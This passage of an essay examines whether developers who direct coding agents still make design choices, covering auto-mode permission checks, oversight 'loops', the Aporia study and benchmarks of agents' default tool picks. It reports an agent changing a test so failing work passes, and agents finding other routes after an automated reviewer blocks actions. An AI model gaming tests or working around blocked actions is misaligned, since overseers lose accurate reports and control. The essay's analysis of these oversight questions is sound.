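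Dash (2026) takes the comparison further in *Coding agents as the new compilers*. He remembers older programmers who at first checked the assembly code (a readable form of machine instructions) that their compilers produced, but stopped as they learned to trust the compiler. Dash thinks people may now stop inspecting code altogether. They would instead write the specification, make sure the agent has enough context, and enforce tests on the result, including tests by a named person accountable for it.

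The analogy is flawed because a compiler starts from a specified meaning and preserves it. If a developer writes code that keeps users signed in for 14 days, a correct compiler produces a program that does the same. But if she asks an agent to "add a login page", the agent has to choose how long users stay signed in.

Critics disagree about how to put this objection. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, emphasises that compilers are deterministic and offer guarantees about what the translated program will do. The programmer Alperen Keles thinks the main issue is how much a request leaves unspecified, rather than unpredictability or mistakes. He imagines a model that never hallucinates and always builds some reasonable version of what the user asked for. Someone who asks it for a note-taking app still hasn't said which of a vast number of possible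 apps they want, so the model has to guess how to store the notes, how to handle errors and how secure to make the app.

I find Keles's version more convincing because it doesn't depend on how good the models are. Even an agent that built the same flawless login page every time would have chosen how long a session lasts.

Keles's version is also a reply to people who expect developers to come to trust agents as they did compilers. Tomassetti, in *AI Coding Feels Like Using an Unreliable Compiler*, recalls that compilers had bugs too, and gives the example of a Microsoft compiler that mishandled variables in loops. He thinks agents are like unreliable compilers, whose output people need to check. Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, adds that a dependable compiler is the product of a software community as well as a piece of code. Agents may well become more reliable,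 and communities may form around them, but a reliable agent still can't implement an intention that the developer never expressed.

Defenders reasonably reply that the developer can tell the agent what she wants. Dash's teams write specifications and tests, so their agents have less to invent. Keles agrees that models do best when people specify the target behaviour well and back it with strong tests. If the developer asks an agent to translate a working login page into another programming language, and a full set of tests describes what the page does, the agent's job is quite close to a compiler's.

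The developer also doesn't have to make every decision. Keles notes that compilers take control away from programmers too, who are mostly glad to lose it. A programmer who requests memory in C gets either a block of at least the size she asked for or a signal that the request failed. She doesn't choose how the system finds the block, and in most programs she doesn't care. Similarly, the developer could specify the parts of the login page that matter to her and let the agent choose the rest.

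A developer can make the important decisions and leave the rest to an agent only if she knows in advance which parts will matter. A C programmer has a written specification of what she can rely on the compiler to do, but a developer who asks an agent to "add a login page" has no equivalent.

Some of the details that defenders are happy to delegate can also turn out to be important. *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), a memo from the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes many habits of agents that a developer with over 20 years' experience had to correct. When a build ran out of memory, an agent raised the memory limit instead of investigating why the build needed so much. Another time, an agent passed a value into part of a program that could already get it elsewhere, which made the design more brittle. These look like execution decisions, and the code may work at first,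 but the developer found that such problems might surface only weeks or months later, and that experience mattered most in catching them. Agents have improved a great deal since March 2025 and may make these particular mistakes less often, but the examples show that how to build software can matter as much as what to build.

### Agents compared with employees

Managers may be a better comparison than compilers, because managers expect other people to decide the details they leave out. A head of engineering who asks for a login page assumes the engineer will work out how long sessions last, and may never hear what the engineer decided. Most people would still say she made the decisions that mattered at her level.

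A little evidence suggests that skill in managing people carries over to directing coding agents. Anthropic found that, in sessions that produced code, people in management occupations had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above software engineers. However, Anthropic suggests that managers may simply be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for, which its method counts as evidence of success.

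The comparison also weakens the defenders' case, though. The head of engineering commissioned the login page, set the conditions and accepted the result, but the engineer designed it. If developers now manage agents in the same way, they may keep the most consequential decisions and still stop designing the software, which is much of what critics have been saying.

An engineer also gives a manager some protection that an agent may not. A good engineer asks when a request is unclear, which Claude Code rarely did in the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied. The manager can also hold an engineer accountable for a careless choice.

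The architect has a stronger claim to the design than the manager, because her drawings settle the shape of the house before anyone builds it. Most of the developers Huang and colleagues watched worked more like the architect, writing or revising a plan and then giving it to the agent a few steps at a time. A developer who types four words and merges whatever comes back is more like the architect's client, who decided to have a house built but did not design it.

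## The view that developers should approve less and set limits instead

Some people think developers waste scarce attention when they approve a coding agent's work one step at a time. In their view, a developer should treat the agent roughly as a client treats builders. A client can have a lot of say over a house without watching the work, if she writes a detailed brief, fixes the budget and inspects the result before she pays. Similarly, a developer who wants a login page should decide what it has to do, write tests and set limits for it, let the agent work without stopping, and review the result closely before she merges it.

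This view is a recommendation, so its supporters can accept Zaremba-Pike's complaint that developers have become approvers and take it as a reason to work differently. They also agree that people should keep the important decisions, but they don't think approving or rejecting an agent's work as it goes along is a good way to do that.

### Outside, in and on the loop

Morris (2026) sets out this view in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, published on the website of the software author Martin Fowler. Morris divides software work into two loops. In the "why" loop, people turn an idea into working software, try it and revise the idea. In the "how" loop, people or agents produce the specifications, code, tests and infrastructure that the software needs. For example, learning that customers keep forgetting their passwords is part of the why loop, and writing the code that sends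 them a sign-in link is part of the how loop. The how loop also contains smaller loops, the innermost of which writes and tests a piece of code.

Morris thinks humans will keep running the why loop, because they are the ones who want the software. The dispute is about where they should stand in relation to the how loop:

- A developer *outside* the loop says what she wants and leaves the rest to the agent, as in vibe coding.
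- A developer *in* the loop checks the work as the agent produces it, often line by line.
- A developer *on* the loop builds and maintains the specifications, quality checks and guidance that the agent works under. Morris calls this collection the harness, which is a broader use of the word than the program that runs an agent's tool calls.

The difference between being in the loop and on the loop is clearest when something goes wrong. Suppose an agent writes a login page that allows unlimited password guesses. A developer in the loop fixes the page or tells the agent to fix it, while a developer on the loop adds a test or a rule so that the agent catches the fault on this page and on later ones.

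Morris recommends standing on the loop. Messy code eventually wastes time and money, because agents work faster and get stuck less often in well-structured code. This is a reason not to stay outside the loop, even though users don't care whether the code is tidy. A developer who stays in the loop becomes a bottleneck, because agents write code faster than she can inspect it. Morris concedes that a person can sometimes fix in seconds a problem that an agent keeps failing to solve. Fixing it directly may then be a better use of her attention, because a new rule takes time to write and helps only if the problem comes back.

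### Where people still look

Osmani (2026), in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, wants people to settle the product's intent, the system's design and the quality standard before the agent starts, then judge the evidence that the work is right and decide whether to merge it. Automated checks handle most of what comes between. He would still have people read code where the checks are weak, or where someone has to judge how easy it will be to maintain.

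His sample prompt tells the agent to implement only the acceptance criteria in a particular issue (a written request for work), and not to touch sign-in, billing, database migrations or the conditions in existing tests. The agent must run three sets of checks, and stop and explain if it can't run one. It then opens a draft pull request listing the checks it ran, the remaining risks and any decision a person still has to make, but it may not merge the changes.

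Osmani's main reason is that his attention doesn't grow with the number of agents. He can have five or ten sessions open at the same time, and he once typed a request for a dark mode into the wrong project, where the agent began building it even though the project didn't need one. The checks also take time. When he tried a small automated setup on a film app, one feature that passed every check took 7 minutes, while another that was rejected twice and needed a human decision took 56.

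The developers of Claude Code have gone further in automating review. In July 2026, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic described their process to Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. An automated reviewer checks every pull request. A person, called a code owner, must also approve any change to the most critical parts of the product, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives in every session). Changes to the "outer layers" increasingly get only the automated review.

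According to Wu, this took more than six months. People reviewed everything at first, and the team stopped requiring human review only for files where the automated reviewer was catching all the issues. When a change causes an incident, the team adds that change to a set of test cases that future versions of the reviewer must pass.

This is a careful way to hand over review, but the team can count only the issues that somebody noticed. If an agent picked an odd way to store settings and nobody complained, the reviewer's record would still look perfect. Anthropic also has unusually extensive infrastructure for testing its own product, and it sells both the agent and the reviewer. Morris and Osmani argue mostly from experience. None of these sources compares developers who set limits with developers who approve each step when both do the same work.

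### Automatic checks instead of permission prompts

Toolmakers have made it much easier to approve less. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that frequent permission prompts stopped developers from starting a large task and walking away. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automatic checking, which it calls auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In late October it began extending that default to most Claude apps on the same plans. According to Anthropic, recent versions of Claude Code start terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every plan, except in organisations that use its settings for US health-privacy law.

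In auto mode, a second model reviews most actions other than reading files and editing files inside the project folder. It blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or beyond what the developer asked for. Claude then usually finds a safer approach or asks the developer. Permission prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Anthropic argues that developers face prompts for dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, and that they approve nearly every request. Vorwerck (2026) adds in *Running auto mode in production* that checking every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic also reports that, among its business customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. That figure is weak evidence that developers should approve less and set limits instead,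 because keen users may be the first to adopt the mode, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure how well anyone chose their contents. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Other makers have moved in the same direction, though not all have changed their defaults. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a similar automatic review, which became the recommended default in May 2026. That month Cursor also stopped offering the "Ask Every Time" setting to new users, although they can get the same behaviour by leaving their list of pre-approved actions empty. Its cloud agents, which run on their own machines, never ask for approval.

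OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* sets out much the same principle, that only higher-risk actions should stop for review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a second agent that answers permission requests in the user's place. In their example of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, 720 went beyond the sandbox, the area where Codex can act freely, and each of those would once have interrupted a person. The second agent refused seven, and Codex found another route for four of them, so three reached the user. Trębacz and colleagues argue that constant requests make people less safe, because frustrated users switch the protections off or approve commands they don't understand. Even so, OpenAI recommends in its permissions guide that users start with the mode that asks them, and in the desktop app they have to enable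 automatic review before they can select it.

According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, VS Code also keeps manual approval as the default. Users can instead have a model judge each action, allow everything, or choose Autopilot, which works without approvals until it considers the task complete. GitHub (2026) released Autopilot as a preview that spring.

### What limits leave open

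These checks restrict the agent's actions but not its design choices. Suppose the agent decides to keep users signed in for thirty days, which may be far too long. It makes this change by editing a file in the project folder, and Claude Code's check skips such edits. OpenAI's reviewer doesn't run for routine actions inside the sandbox either, and it looks mainly for leaked data, misused credentials and destructive commands. If the agent tried to change the live user database, however, Claude Code's check would block it by default.

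The old prompts presented one edit or command at a time, so they gave developers little chance to review the design. But fewer interruptions can also mean fewer questions about the design. Auto mode discourages clarifying questions, and Microsoft's Autopilot answers the agent's questions itself when they would hold up the work. The developer may never see a question about whether customers should sign in with a password or an emailed link, for example. Wu told Willison that Anthropic trains Claude to make good assumptions when a request isn't specific. This makes the agent more useful, but it also leaves more of the design decisions to the agent.

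Supporters of limits can reply that they never meant only permissions. In Claude Code, a developer can still ask for a plan, correct it, and switch to auto mode once she approves it. She can also limit the design with automated checks for architecture rules, which Osmani recommends. Such a check could reject a login page that reads billing records directly, but only if somebody thought of the rule beforehand.

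Tests have the same weakness, and agents often write them too. Osmani warns that an agent can make a failing test pass by changing the test. He imagines asking an agent to add GitHub as a sign-in option on a page with room for only three. The agent adds GitHub, drops an option that customers wanted, and changes the test to match, so every check passes.

Limits can prevent some of this. Osmani's sample prompt forbids changing the conditions in existing tests, and Claude Code's check blocks attempts to delete or disable security tests. Neither helps if the test was never written, as often happened in Mitsui's experiment. If one agent writes both the login page and its tests, it may well write tests that treat thirty-day sessions as correct.

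The best reply is that the developer can write the acceptance criteria herself and leave the implementation to the agent. She might require that sessions end after 14 days, that emailed links expire after 15 minutes, and that 10 wrong guesses lock the account for an hour. She has then chosen how the page behaves in these respects, and it is hard to see why she should also have to read the code that counts the guesses to be the person who decided.

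Setting limits works only for behaviour that the developer foresees. Shihipar told Willison that "a codebase is a spec", and maybe the only copy, because nobody knows every branch of it. He was arguing that teams can now safely rewrite old programs if they have good tests. But if he is right about codebases, a developer's written criteria usually cover only part of what a program does, and the agent's code determines the rest.

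Criteria also don't show the developer how the code works. Osmani once merged a feature for marking favourites after its tests passed and it seemed fine in his browser. A few days later he wanted to adjust what happened when a user tapped the icon, and found that he couldn't explain how the feature worked. He admits he hadn't thought much about verifying it. Better tests might have caught the problem with the icon, but he still wouldn't have understood the feature, as he wanted to before directing the agent to change it.

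### A decision-maker or an observer?

Supporters of limits want a developer to make most of her decisions before the agent starts work. The scale that Feng and colleagues proposed describes her part while the agent works, so a developer who lets the agent run to the end is close to an observer on it. But if she writes a rule that every sign-in link must expire after fifteen minutes, it applies to each page the agent builds from then on. She probably influences the software more that way than by approving a hundred edits.

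That is true only if she writes the rules. Anthropic wrote the default list of actions that auto mode blocks. Cursor lets users add limits in plain English, such as requiring approval for every command to Amazon's cloud service, but tells them that they don't need to configure anything. Some users didn't deliberately choose automatic review. The card asking permission to run a command included a ticked box marked "Enable Auto-review", according to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*. Anyone who clicked Run without unticking it changed the setting for later commands too. When Boudreaux objected in *Run mode not respected* that this violated users' consent, Cursor replied that the box was "an intentional nudge".

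Agents can take over writing the limits too. Morris describes a next stage in which agents study test results and data from the running software, then recommend changes to their own harness. At first, people consider these recommendations one by one. Later, the agents score them for risk, cost and benefit, and changes with good enough scores go through automatically. Morris accepts that this might end up looking a lot like vibe coding, at least for standard work, but expects the software to be more robust. While people still review each recommendation, a developer would again be an approver, but of rules instead of code, and once changes go through automatically, she would mostly be watching.

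The Claude Code team approves less but still makes decisions, since it worked out file by file where it could do without a human reviewer. A developer who types "add a login page" in auto mode, with no tests or rules of her own, gives up the approvals without making the decisions that should replace them.

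## The difference between steering an agent and making a design choice

People on all sides of this dispute talk about decisions, but they don't always mean decisions about the design. How often a developer intervenes can give the wrong impression of how much she is in charge. She might interrupt an agent nine times in an afternoon without affecting the design much, or settle an important part of it by pressing yes once.

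Steering means directing or correcting an agent's course through instructions, interruptions and feedback. A design choice is a selection among known alternatives for how software behaves or is built, made for a reason the chooser could state. Suppose the login page needs a limit on how long users stay signed in. The developer makes a design choice about that limit if she meets four conditions:

1. She knows there is a fork, a point where the software could reasonably go more than one way. Here, she realises that the page needs some limit and that nothing has settled it yet.
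2. She has alternatives in view, such as one day and thirty days.
3. She has a criterion for judging them. For example, many of her customers use shared computers, where a forgotten session is dangerous.
4. She selects by that criterion. She picks one day because of the shared computers, and would have picked it even if the agent had listed it last.

These conditions apply to each fork separately. She could meet all four for the sign-in method and none for the session length, even if she approved both with the same click. It therefore makes more sense to ask which parts of the page she designed than whether she designed it.

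The conditions closely match Questions, Options, Criteria, a 1991 notation for writing down design reasoning. As Kasibatla and colleagues explain, Questions identify the key issues in a design, Options are possible answers, and Criteria are grounds for evaluating the options. For the login page, the Question might be how long a session should last, and the Options one, fourteen or thirty days. The Criteria might be safety on shared computers and how often customers have to sign in again. A one-day session is safer than a thirty-day one but makes customers sign in more often.

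Someone who can write down the Question knows there is a choice to make, and someone who can fill in the Options and Criteria has alternatives and a way to judge them. It is harder to tell whether anyone used the criteria to choose, because a person or an agent can fill in the notation afterwards. The record is still useful. *MSc-IT Study Material*, a set of course notes that covers the notation, points out that if a better solution turns up later, the record shows whether the designers had considered and rejected it or had never considered it. Readers usually can't tell which from the finished program.

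A developer can meet the requirement to have alternatives in view without comparing them when she makes the decision. Zannier, Chiasson and Maurer interviewed 25 software designers for *A model of design decision making based on empirical results of interviews* (2007) and found that the more structured a decision was, the less the designer considered options. An experienced engineer scrambles passwords before storing them without considering plain text, and it would be odd to say that she hadn't designed that part of the page. She meets the requirement because, if a colleague asked, she could name the alternative and explain why she would never use it. A developer who didn't know there was more than one way to store passwords couldn't do this, even if her page stored them in the same way.

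### Steering without choosing

In *One Tool, One Taste?*, Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026) studied 73 graduate students who each built a promotional website for a different real business with Lovable. Nine of the students recorded their screens and thought aloud as they worked. Their opening prompts all asked the tool to build something. Only 11% of their later prompts did, while 56% asked for more or less of some quality, with words like "professional", "modern" or "inviting".

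A student who asks Lovable for a more modern page is steering it. Suppose it responds with a new font, a dark background and a different layout. She may not realise that the layout was open to choice, and she sees no alternative because each request produces one finished design. Her wish for a modern page doesn't help her choose between two layouts that both look modern. If she says "cool" and moves on, she has met none of the four conditions with regard to the layout.

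The students' words reflect this difference. When they described the work in progress, they made themselves the subject about two-thirds of the time, but when they said who had made the website, they credited the AI about two-thirds of the time. But nine students building small websites are weak evidence about professional developers, and Boussioux and colleagues partly used AI to categorize the recordings.

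Open-source developers also steer agents often, mostly after the agent has finished. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users pushed back on completed work in about 46% of turns but interrupted the agent in only 4.5%. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and meticulously corrects the output.

Some of that nitpicking involves design choices. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervene while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), that its approach was wrong or overcomplicated (54%), and that it had changed more than they requested (51%). A developer who stops an agent because its approach is overcomplicated usually has a simpler one in mind and a reason to prefer it, so she probably meets all four conditions. If she stops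 it because it misunderstood her, she is enforcing a choice she has already made. Her correction keeps the agent from building something else but adds nothing new to the design.

Many developers also want to hear about choices sooner. In the same survey, 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Developers who had intervened because of a misunderstanding were more likely to want this than those who hadn't (66% compared with 40%).

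### Two kinds of yes

An approval can take two seconds and still be a design choice. Suppose a customer complained last month about having to sign in every morning, and the developer decided that fourteen-day sessions were a fair compromise between convenience and safety. When the agent's plan proposes fourteen days, she recognises the figure and approves it. She did the thinking earlier, so the speed of her approval is weak evidence of its quality.

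Nikos, the fictional programmer whose conference website hid reviewers' names but not authors' names, also pressed yes. Kasibatla and colleagues call this single-blind review. He would have preferred double-blind review, which hides both, so he had an alternative and perhaps a reason for it, but he never used them because he didn't notice the choice. A developer who doesn't know a choice exists can have strong and sensible preferences that make no difference to the software.

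Nikos could have made a design choice by approving the same plan. If he had noticed the line and reasoned that his field was so small that reviewers would guess the authors anyway, he would have chosen single-blind review. The click and the website would have been the same.

| What the developer does | Does she steer the agent? | Does she make a design choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a "more modern" page three times, then accepts it | Yes | Not about the layout |
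| Tells the agent to fix a failing test | Yes | Usually not, since the test already states what should happen |
| Stops the agent from adding a second database because one is easier to maintain | Yes | Yes |
| Approves fourteen-day sessions after weighing them against shorter ones | Barely | Yes |
| Approves a plan without noticing that it has thirty-day sessions | Barely | Not about the sessions |

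### The Aporia experiment

Aporia, a VS Code tool built by Kasibatla and colleagues, is meant to bring design choices to the programmer's attention before an agent writes the code. The programmer types a goal, and an agent writes yes-or-no questions about it. The questions appear five at a time because early testers found too many at once overwhelming. Clicking on a question opens a panel with arguments for each answer and links to the relevant code. In the 1991 notation, yes and no are the Options, and the arguments and code supply the Criteria.

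The answers go into an editable list called the Decision Bank. A second agent turns each answer into tests, and a third writes the program. In another version of the story, Nikos uses Aporia and gets a question about whether to hide reviewers' identities from authors. Reading it reminds him that he wants to hide authors' identities from reviewers too, so he types that as a comment and clicks yes.

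Kasibatla and colleagues tested Aporia with 14 programmers: six professional engineers, six graduate students and two undergraduates. Each participant did two 25-minute tasks on the conference website, one with Aporia and one with Claude Code. One task was to control who could see what about a paper, as in the story. The other was to give organisers a filtered and ranked list of people who could review it. Both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers varied the order of the tools and the tasks.

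With Aporia, participants made 13.5 times as many elicited decisions (those that answer a question from the assistant) as with Claude Code. This is unsurprising, because Aporia is designed to ask questions and Claude Code asked them only sporadically. More interestingly, participants made 2.99 times as many decisions overall, including those they raised themselves.

Kasibatla and colleagues acknowledge that this figure depends partly on subjective counting. In Aporia, each answered question or added decision counted as one. For Claude Code, the researchers had to divide people's free-form messages by hand into decisions of about the same size, and dividing them more finely would have narrowed the gap. Also, not every decision they counted was a design choice. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions without thinking deeply, and those answers still counted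 toward Aporia's total.

A better test is whether people knew what they had built. After each task, participants described their program's policies without looking at the code or the website, and the researchers compared these descriptions with the code. With Aporia, 4.7% of the policies they described conflicted with the code, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the program let those users open the paper. Participants described 10 or 11 policies on average with either tool, so there was roughly one conflict per person with Claude Code and one for every two people with Aporia.

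Some of the improvement may have come from better code rather than better understanding. Aporia runs the tests it has written for each decision, so its programs may have followed participants' wishes more often. The experiment can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the tests or the Decision Bank.

Participants also failed to mention some policies. One person's program sorted the possible reviewers alphabetically, although the description said nothing about their order. These omissions are the study's closest measure of silent choices, although people can leave out a policy they know about. Participants averaged 1.71 omissions with Aporia and 2.57 with Claude Code, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study gives fairly good evidence that Aporia's users were more often right about the policies they described, but only weak evidence that they overlooked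 fewer policies.

It also found real people like Nikos. While describing a program built with Claude Code, one participant realised that the plan hadn't covered all the stages a paper goes through, and said, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan." Seven participants voiced doubts about their designs when describing them after using Claude Code, and the researchers saw nothing similar after Aporia. When asked what had alerted them to a decision, Aporia's users most often credited its questions, while Claude Code's users relied mainly on what they already knew.

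Fourteen people is a small sample, and the researchers chose open-ended tasks with many decisions. They don't claim that Aporia would help with fixing a bug.

### Who decides which questions to ask

A critic could accept these results and still call Aporia's users approvers. The agent chooses and words the questions, writes the arguments on both sides and offers only two answers. Setting the agenda gives it a lot of power over the outcome, and a programmer busy answering thirty questions may never think of a question the agent left out.

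But Aporia's users can depart from the agenda. They can dismiss a question, add a comment to an answer, change or revoke an earlier decision, or enter a custom decision about something the agent hasn't raised. Nikos needs a comment to get double-blind review, because the question covers only half of it. Later in the story, he adds a custom decision that administrators can always see everything.

Some of the real participants used this freedom too. One entered a custom decision to exclude reviewers who had mentored or funded a paper's authors. This was a reasonable idea, but the website had no data on either. Three changed their decisions in the Decision Bank. Four found some of the questions irrelevant, and one described questions as "too detailed" or "too obvious", so these four weren't simply accepting the agent's view of what mattered.

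Kasibatla and colleagues don't report how many comments, dismissals and custom decisions there were. If they were rare, the agent mostly set the agenda, even though the tool let people change it.

According to the published ratios, Aporia's users made 13.5 times as many elicited decisions as Claude Code's users, but only 2.99 times as many decisions in total. Since elicited decisions can't outnumber all decisions, they were at most about 22% of the total with Claude Code. People using Claude Code therefore raised most of their decisions themselves, which gave them more control over the agenda, but they made only about a third as many decisions.

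A developer can also make a design choice about a question that someone else raised. If a colleague asks her how long sessions should last, and she thinks of the shared computers and says one day, the choice is hers. An agent's question can lead to the same kind of choice, although the way the agent presents it may affect the answer. One participant in the Aporia study saw from the linked code that the website already limited each paper to three reviewers. They said they would normally have answered no, but went along with the existing limit to stay consistent with the code. They had that reason because the agent showed them the code.

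An approver can therefore make design choices, though critics are right that she has less influence than someone who defines the options herself.

The objection is much stronger when nobody raises the question at all. Kasibatla and colleagues accept that their agent may fail to ask something valuable. Because systems that ask questions need the developer or the model to identify those questions in advance, *AssumptionMiner* (2026) presents a tool that lists the assumptions the model made as it wrote the code. The developer can then confirm or change each one. The list might include a thirty-day session limit that nobody had thought to ask about. But the model still has to identify the limit as an assumption worth listing, and the developer sees the list only after the program is finished, when she may be reluctant to change it.

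### What the 70% and 20% figures count

The same distinction matters for interpreting Anthropic's finding that people make about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions in Claude Code sessions. Anthropic sorted the decisions by subject, so its categories don't distinguish a person who weighed several approaches from one who knew of only one.

Many architects would also object to Anthropic counting the choice of programming language as execution. Keim, Hey and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy for Design Decisions in Software Architecture Documentation*, classified the design decisions in the documents of 17 open-source projects. One of their examples of an architectural decision is "The system is fully written in Java", and their categories also include external libraries, interfaces and algorithms. A team may keep the same language for decades, because changing it usually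 means rewriting the program. But for a script that someone will run once and delete, the language hardly matters, and Anthropic's label seems fair.

Even choices about individual pieces of code can be hard to separate from planning. *A Qualitative Study on the Implementation Design Decisions of Developers* (Liang, Arab and colleagues, 2023) draws on surveys and interviews with 53 professional programmers about how they choose between workable ways to write code. In one example, a developer has to store a grid of numbers. C++ arrays would make the program faster, while Python arrays would be easier for teammates to read. She can't choose well without knowing whether speed or readability matters more, which depends on what the program is for.

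Liang and colleagues found that developers had to keep checking such choices against the requirements and the architecture, and that the choices could change those in turn. On the login page, too, a decision about how to write the code could limit what the product can do. Suppose Claude stores proof of a customer's sign-in only in their browser, with no list on the server. The page works, but if the customer's laptop is stolen, the developer may have no easy way to sign the thief out.

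The two percentages are also difficult to combine, because the overall share depends on how many decisions of each kind a session contains. In a session with 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, a person deciding at Anthropic's average rates would make 7 of the first and 8 of the second, or 15 of the 50. A critic could point out that she made only 30% of the decisions, while a defender could reply that she made 70% of the ones that matter. If the session had 40 planning decisions and 10 execution decisions instead, she would make 30 of the 50 at the same rates.

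The result also depends on where the line between planning and execution is drawn. Suppose that 5 of the 40 execution decisions are about the language, the main libraries and the database, and that she made one of them. An architect who counted those five as planning would find that she made 8 of 15 planning decisions. Her share of the planning would drop from 70% to 53%, although she would still have made the same 15 of the 50 decisions.

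Like the percentages, a total of 15 out of 50 doesn't show how important each decision was. It also doesn't show how many of her 15 decisions met the four conditions, or how many of Claude's 35 she knew about. She may have realised that Claude would pick a session length and been happy with anything sensible, in which case she delegated the decision. If she didn't know there was a length to pick, she couldn't delegate the decision or make it herself. How much she loses depends on what the agent picks when she says nothing.

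## Whether an agent's defaults change what gets built

A default is what the agent chooses when neither the instruction nor the existing code settles the matter. For example, an agent building a login page might make sessions last fourteen days. If the developer would have picked fourteen days anyway, the page is the same even though she didn't make the decision. If she would have picked one day, her customers on shared computers are less safe because she left the choice to the agent. The complaint that developers have become approvers therefore matters more if agents' defaults differ from what developers would have chosen.

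Researchers know a fair amount about what agents pick, at least for technologies such as databases and hosting services, but much less about what developers would have picked on their own.

### Where defaults come from

A model learns to write code from examples, so it is more likely to use tools that appear in many of them. Ong argues in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* that training data is the biggest influence on which technologies agents choose. According to Ong, Anthropic and OpenAI name no preferred framework in their agents' standing instructions. Claude Code's instructions tell the model to follow the project's existing patterns, but an empty project has none, so the model relies on its training.

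Newer models also tend to pick newer tools. *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), a benchmark from the research company Amplifying, tested which database library models chose for a JavaScript project. Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma, from 2019, 79% of the time, while the later Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle, from 2022, every time. Ong and Vikati think more recent training data explains the change. But Amplifying's July 2026 follow-up, *What Fable Actually Chooses*, lists the same training cutoff, August 2025, for both models. The newer model may have learned from a different mix of examples, or Anthropic may have tuned it differently afterwards.

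The environment probably matters too. Codex's cloud version runs in a sandbox where TypeScript and Python are already installed and the network is off while the agent works. The agent can use those tools without risking a failed installation, though Ong hasn't measured how much this affects the agent's choices.

Some defaults depend on what the agent can finish by itself. When Amplifying asked Claude's Fable 5 model to add sign-in to a browser app, the model wrote its own sign-in code instead of using Supabase, a hosted database and sign-in service. Its stated reason was that Supabase needs an account and keys that only the user can create. That makes sense if the agent has to finish the task alone, but a developer could create the account in a few minutes.

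Instruction files can replace all of these defaults, and developers aren't the only people who write them. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) lists five popular agents that can load "skills", which are sets of instructions stored in a project. Vercel, which hosts websites, publishes a skill with more than 40 rules for building in React, and developers can install it with one command. Toolmakers also connect their products directly to agents and write documentation for models to read. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5 recommends a set of tools for building web pages. A developer who starts from someone else's template may therefore adopt a company's preferences without realising it.

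### What Claude Code picks when nobody names a tool

For the original benchmark, Ong and Vikati ran Claude Code on four new projects: a web application built with Next.js, a Python service, a React app that runs in the browser, and a command-line tool. They wrote 100 prompts covering 20 categories of tool, with five phrasings for each category. Typical prompts were "add user authentication" and "i need a database, what should i use". No prompt named a product. Three models answered each relevant prompt three times, and the researchers reset the project after every answer. They collected 2,430 responses and could identify a main pick in 2,073 of them.

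Some results were lopsided. Claude Code chose Vercel in all 86 answers about where to host the JavaScript web projects, and never chose a cloud service from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. In 88 answers about state management (keeping track of the data a web page is using), it chose the Zustand library 57 times. It mentioned Redux, a well-known alternative, 23 times but never chose it.

Claude Code's most common single answer was to write custom code instead of using an outside product. It did this in 252 answers, across 12 of the 20 categories. Custom code was the top pick in only three of those categories: authentication, feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on and off) and real-time updates. Ong later wrote in an article that it was the top pick in all 12, but the original figures contradict this.

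Rewording a request usually made little difference. On average, 76% of the phrasings in a category led to the same top tool. The type of project mattered more. For sign-in, Claude Code chose the NextAuth.js library in 91% of its picks for the Next.js project, but wrote its own code every time for the Python service. A developer who types "add a login page" may get a maintained library or code the agent wrote itself, depending on a framework she chose for other reasons.

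Amplifying repeated the questions in mid-2026 with two newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Custom code made up about 21% of picks for both, compared with 11 to 14% for the earlier models when counted the same way. The table compares the most common answers in the two editions, pooled across projects.

| Category | Three earlier models, February 2026 | Fable 5, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Vercel, 77% | Vercel, 50% |
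| Payments | Stripe, 91% | Stripe, 100% |
| State management | Zustand, 65% | TanStack Query, 53% |
| Caching (keeping copies of data for quick reuse) | Redis, 42% | Custom code, 57% |
| Authentication | Custom code, 48% | Custom code, 64% |
| Feature flags | Custom code, 69% | Custom code, 71% |

Claude Code still picked Vercel in every answer for the Next.js project, but not for the browser app. The change in state management was small, with 16 picks for TanStack Query and 14 for Zustand. Still, several of Claude Code's defaults changed between February and July.

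Amplifying sells private benchmarks to companies that make developer tools, along with products that help agents find and use those tools. So it gains if those companies believe that agents decide which products succeed. It has published the data for the February benchmark, which makes that edition easier to check. But Claude Code both made the picks and recorded them from its responses, and about 85% of the 50 records that the researchers checked by hand were accurate.

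A bigger problem for the argument about approvers is that many of the prompts ask which tool to use, so a developer who typed them would already know she had a choice. She could read the recommendation, ask about alternatives and then decide. A prompt such as "Add user authentication" is closer to the case critics worry about, because the agent can choose a tool without the developer asking which one to use. The published averages combine both kinds of prompt.

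### Defaults that follow the agent or the language

Good engineers might also choose Stripe for payments nearly every time, so a lopsided result doesn't show that the agent chose badly. Cases where the answer changes for the same project are more revealing.

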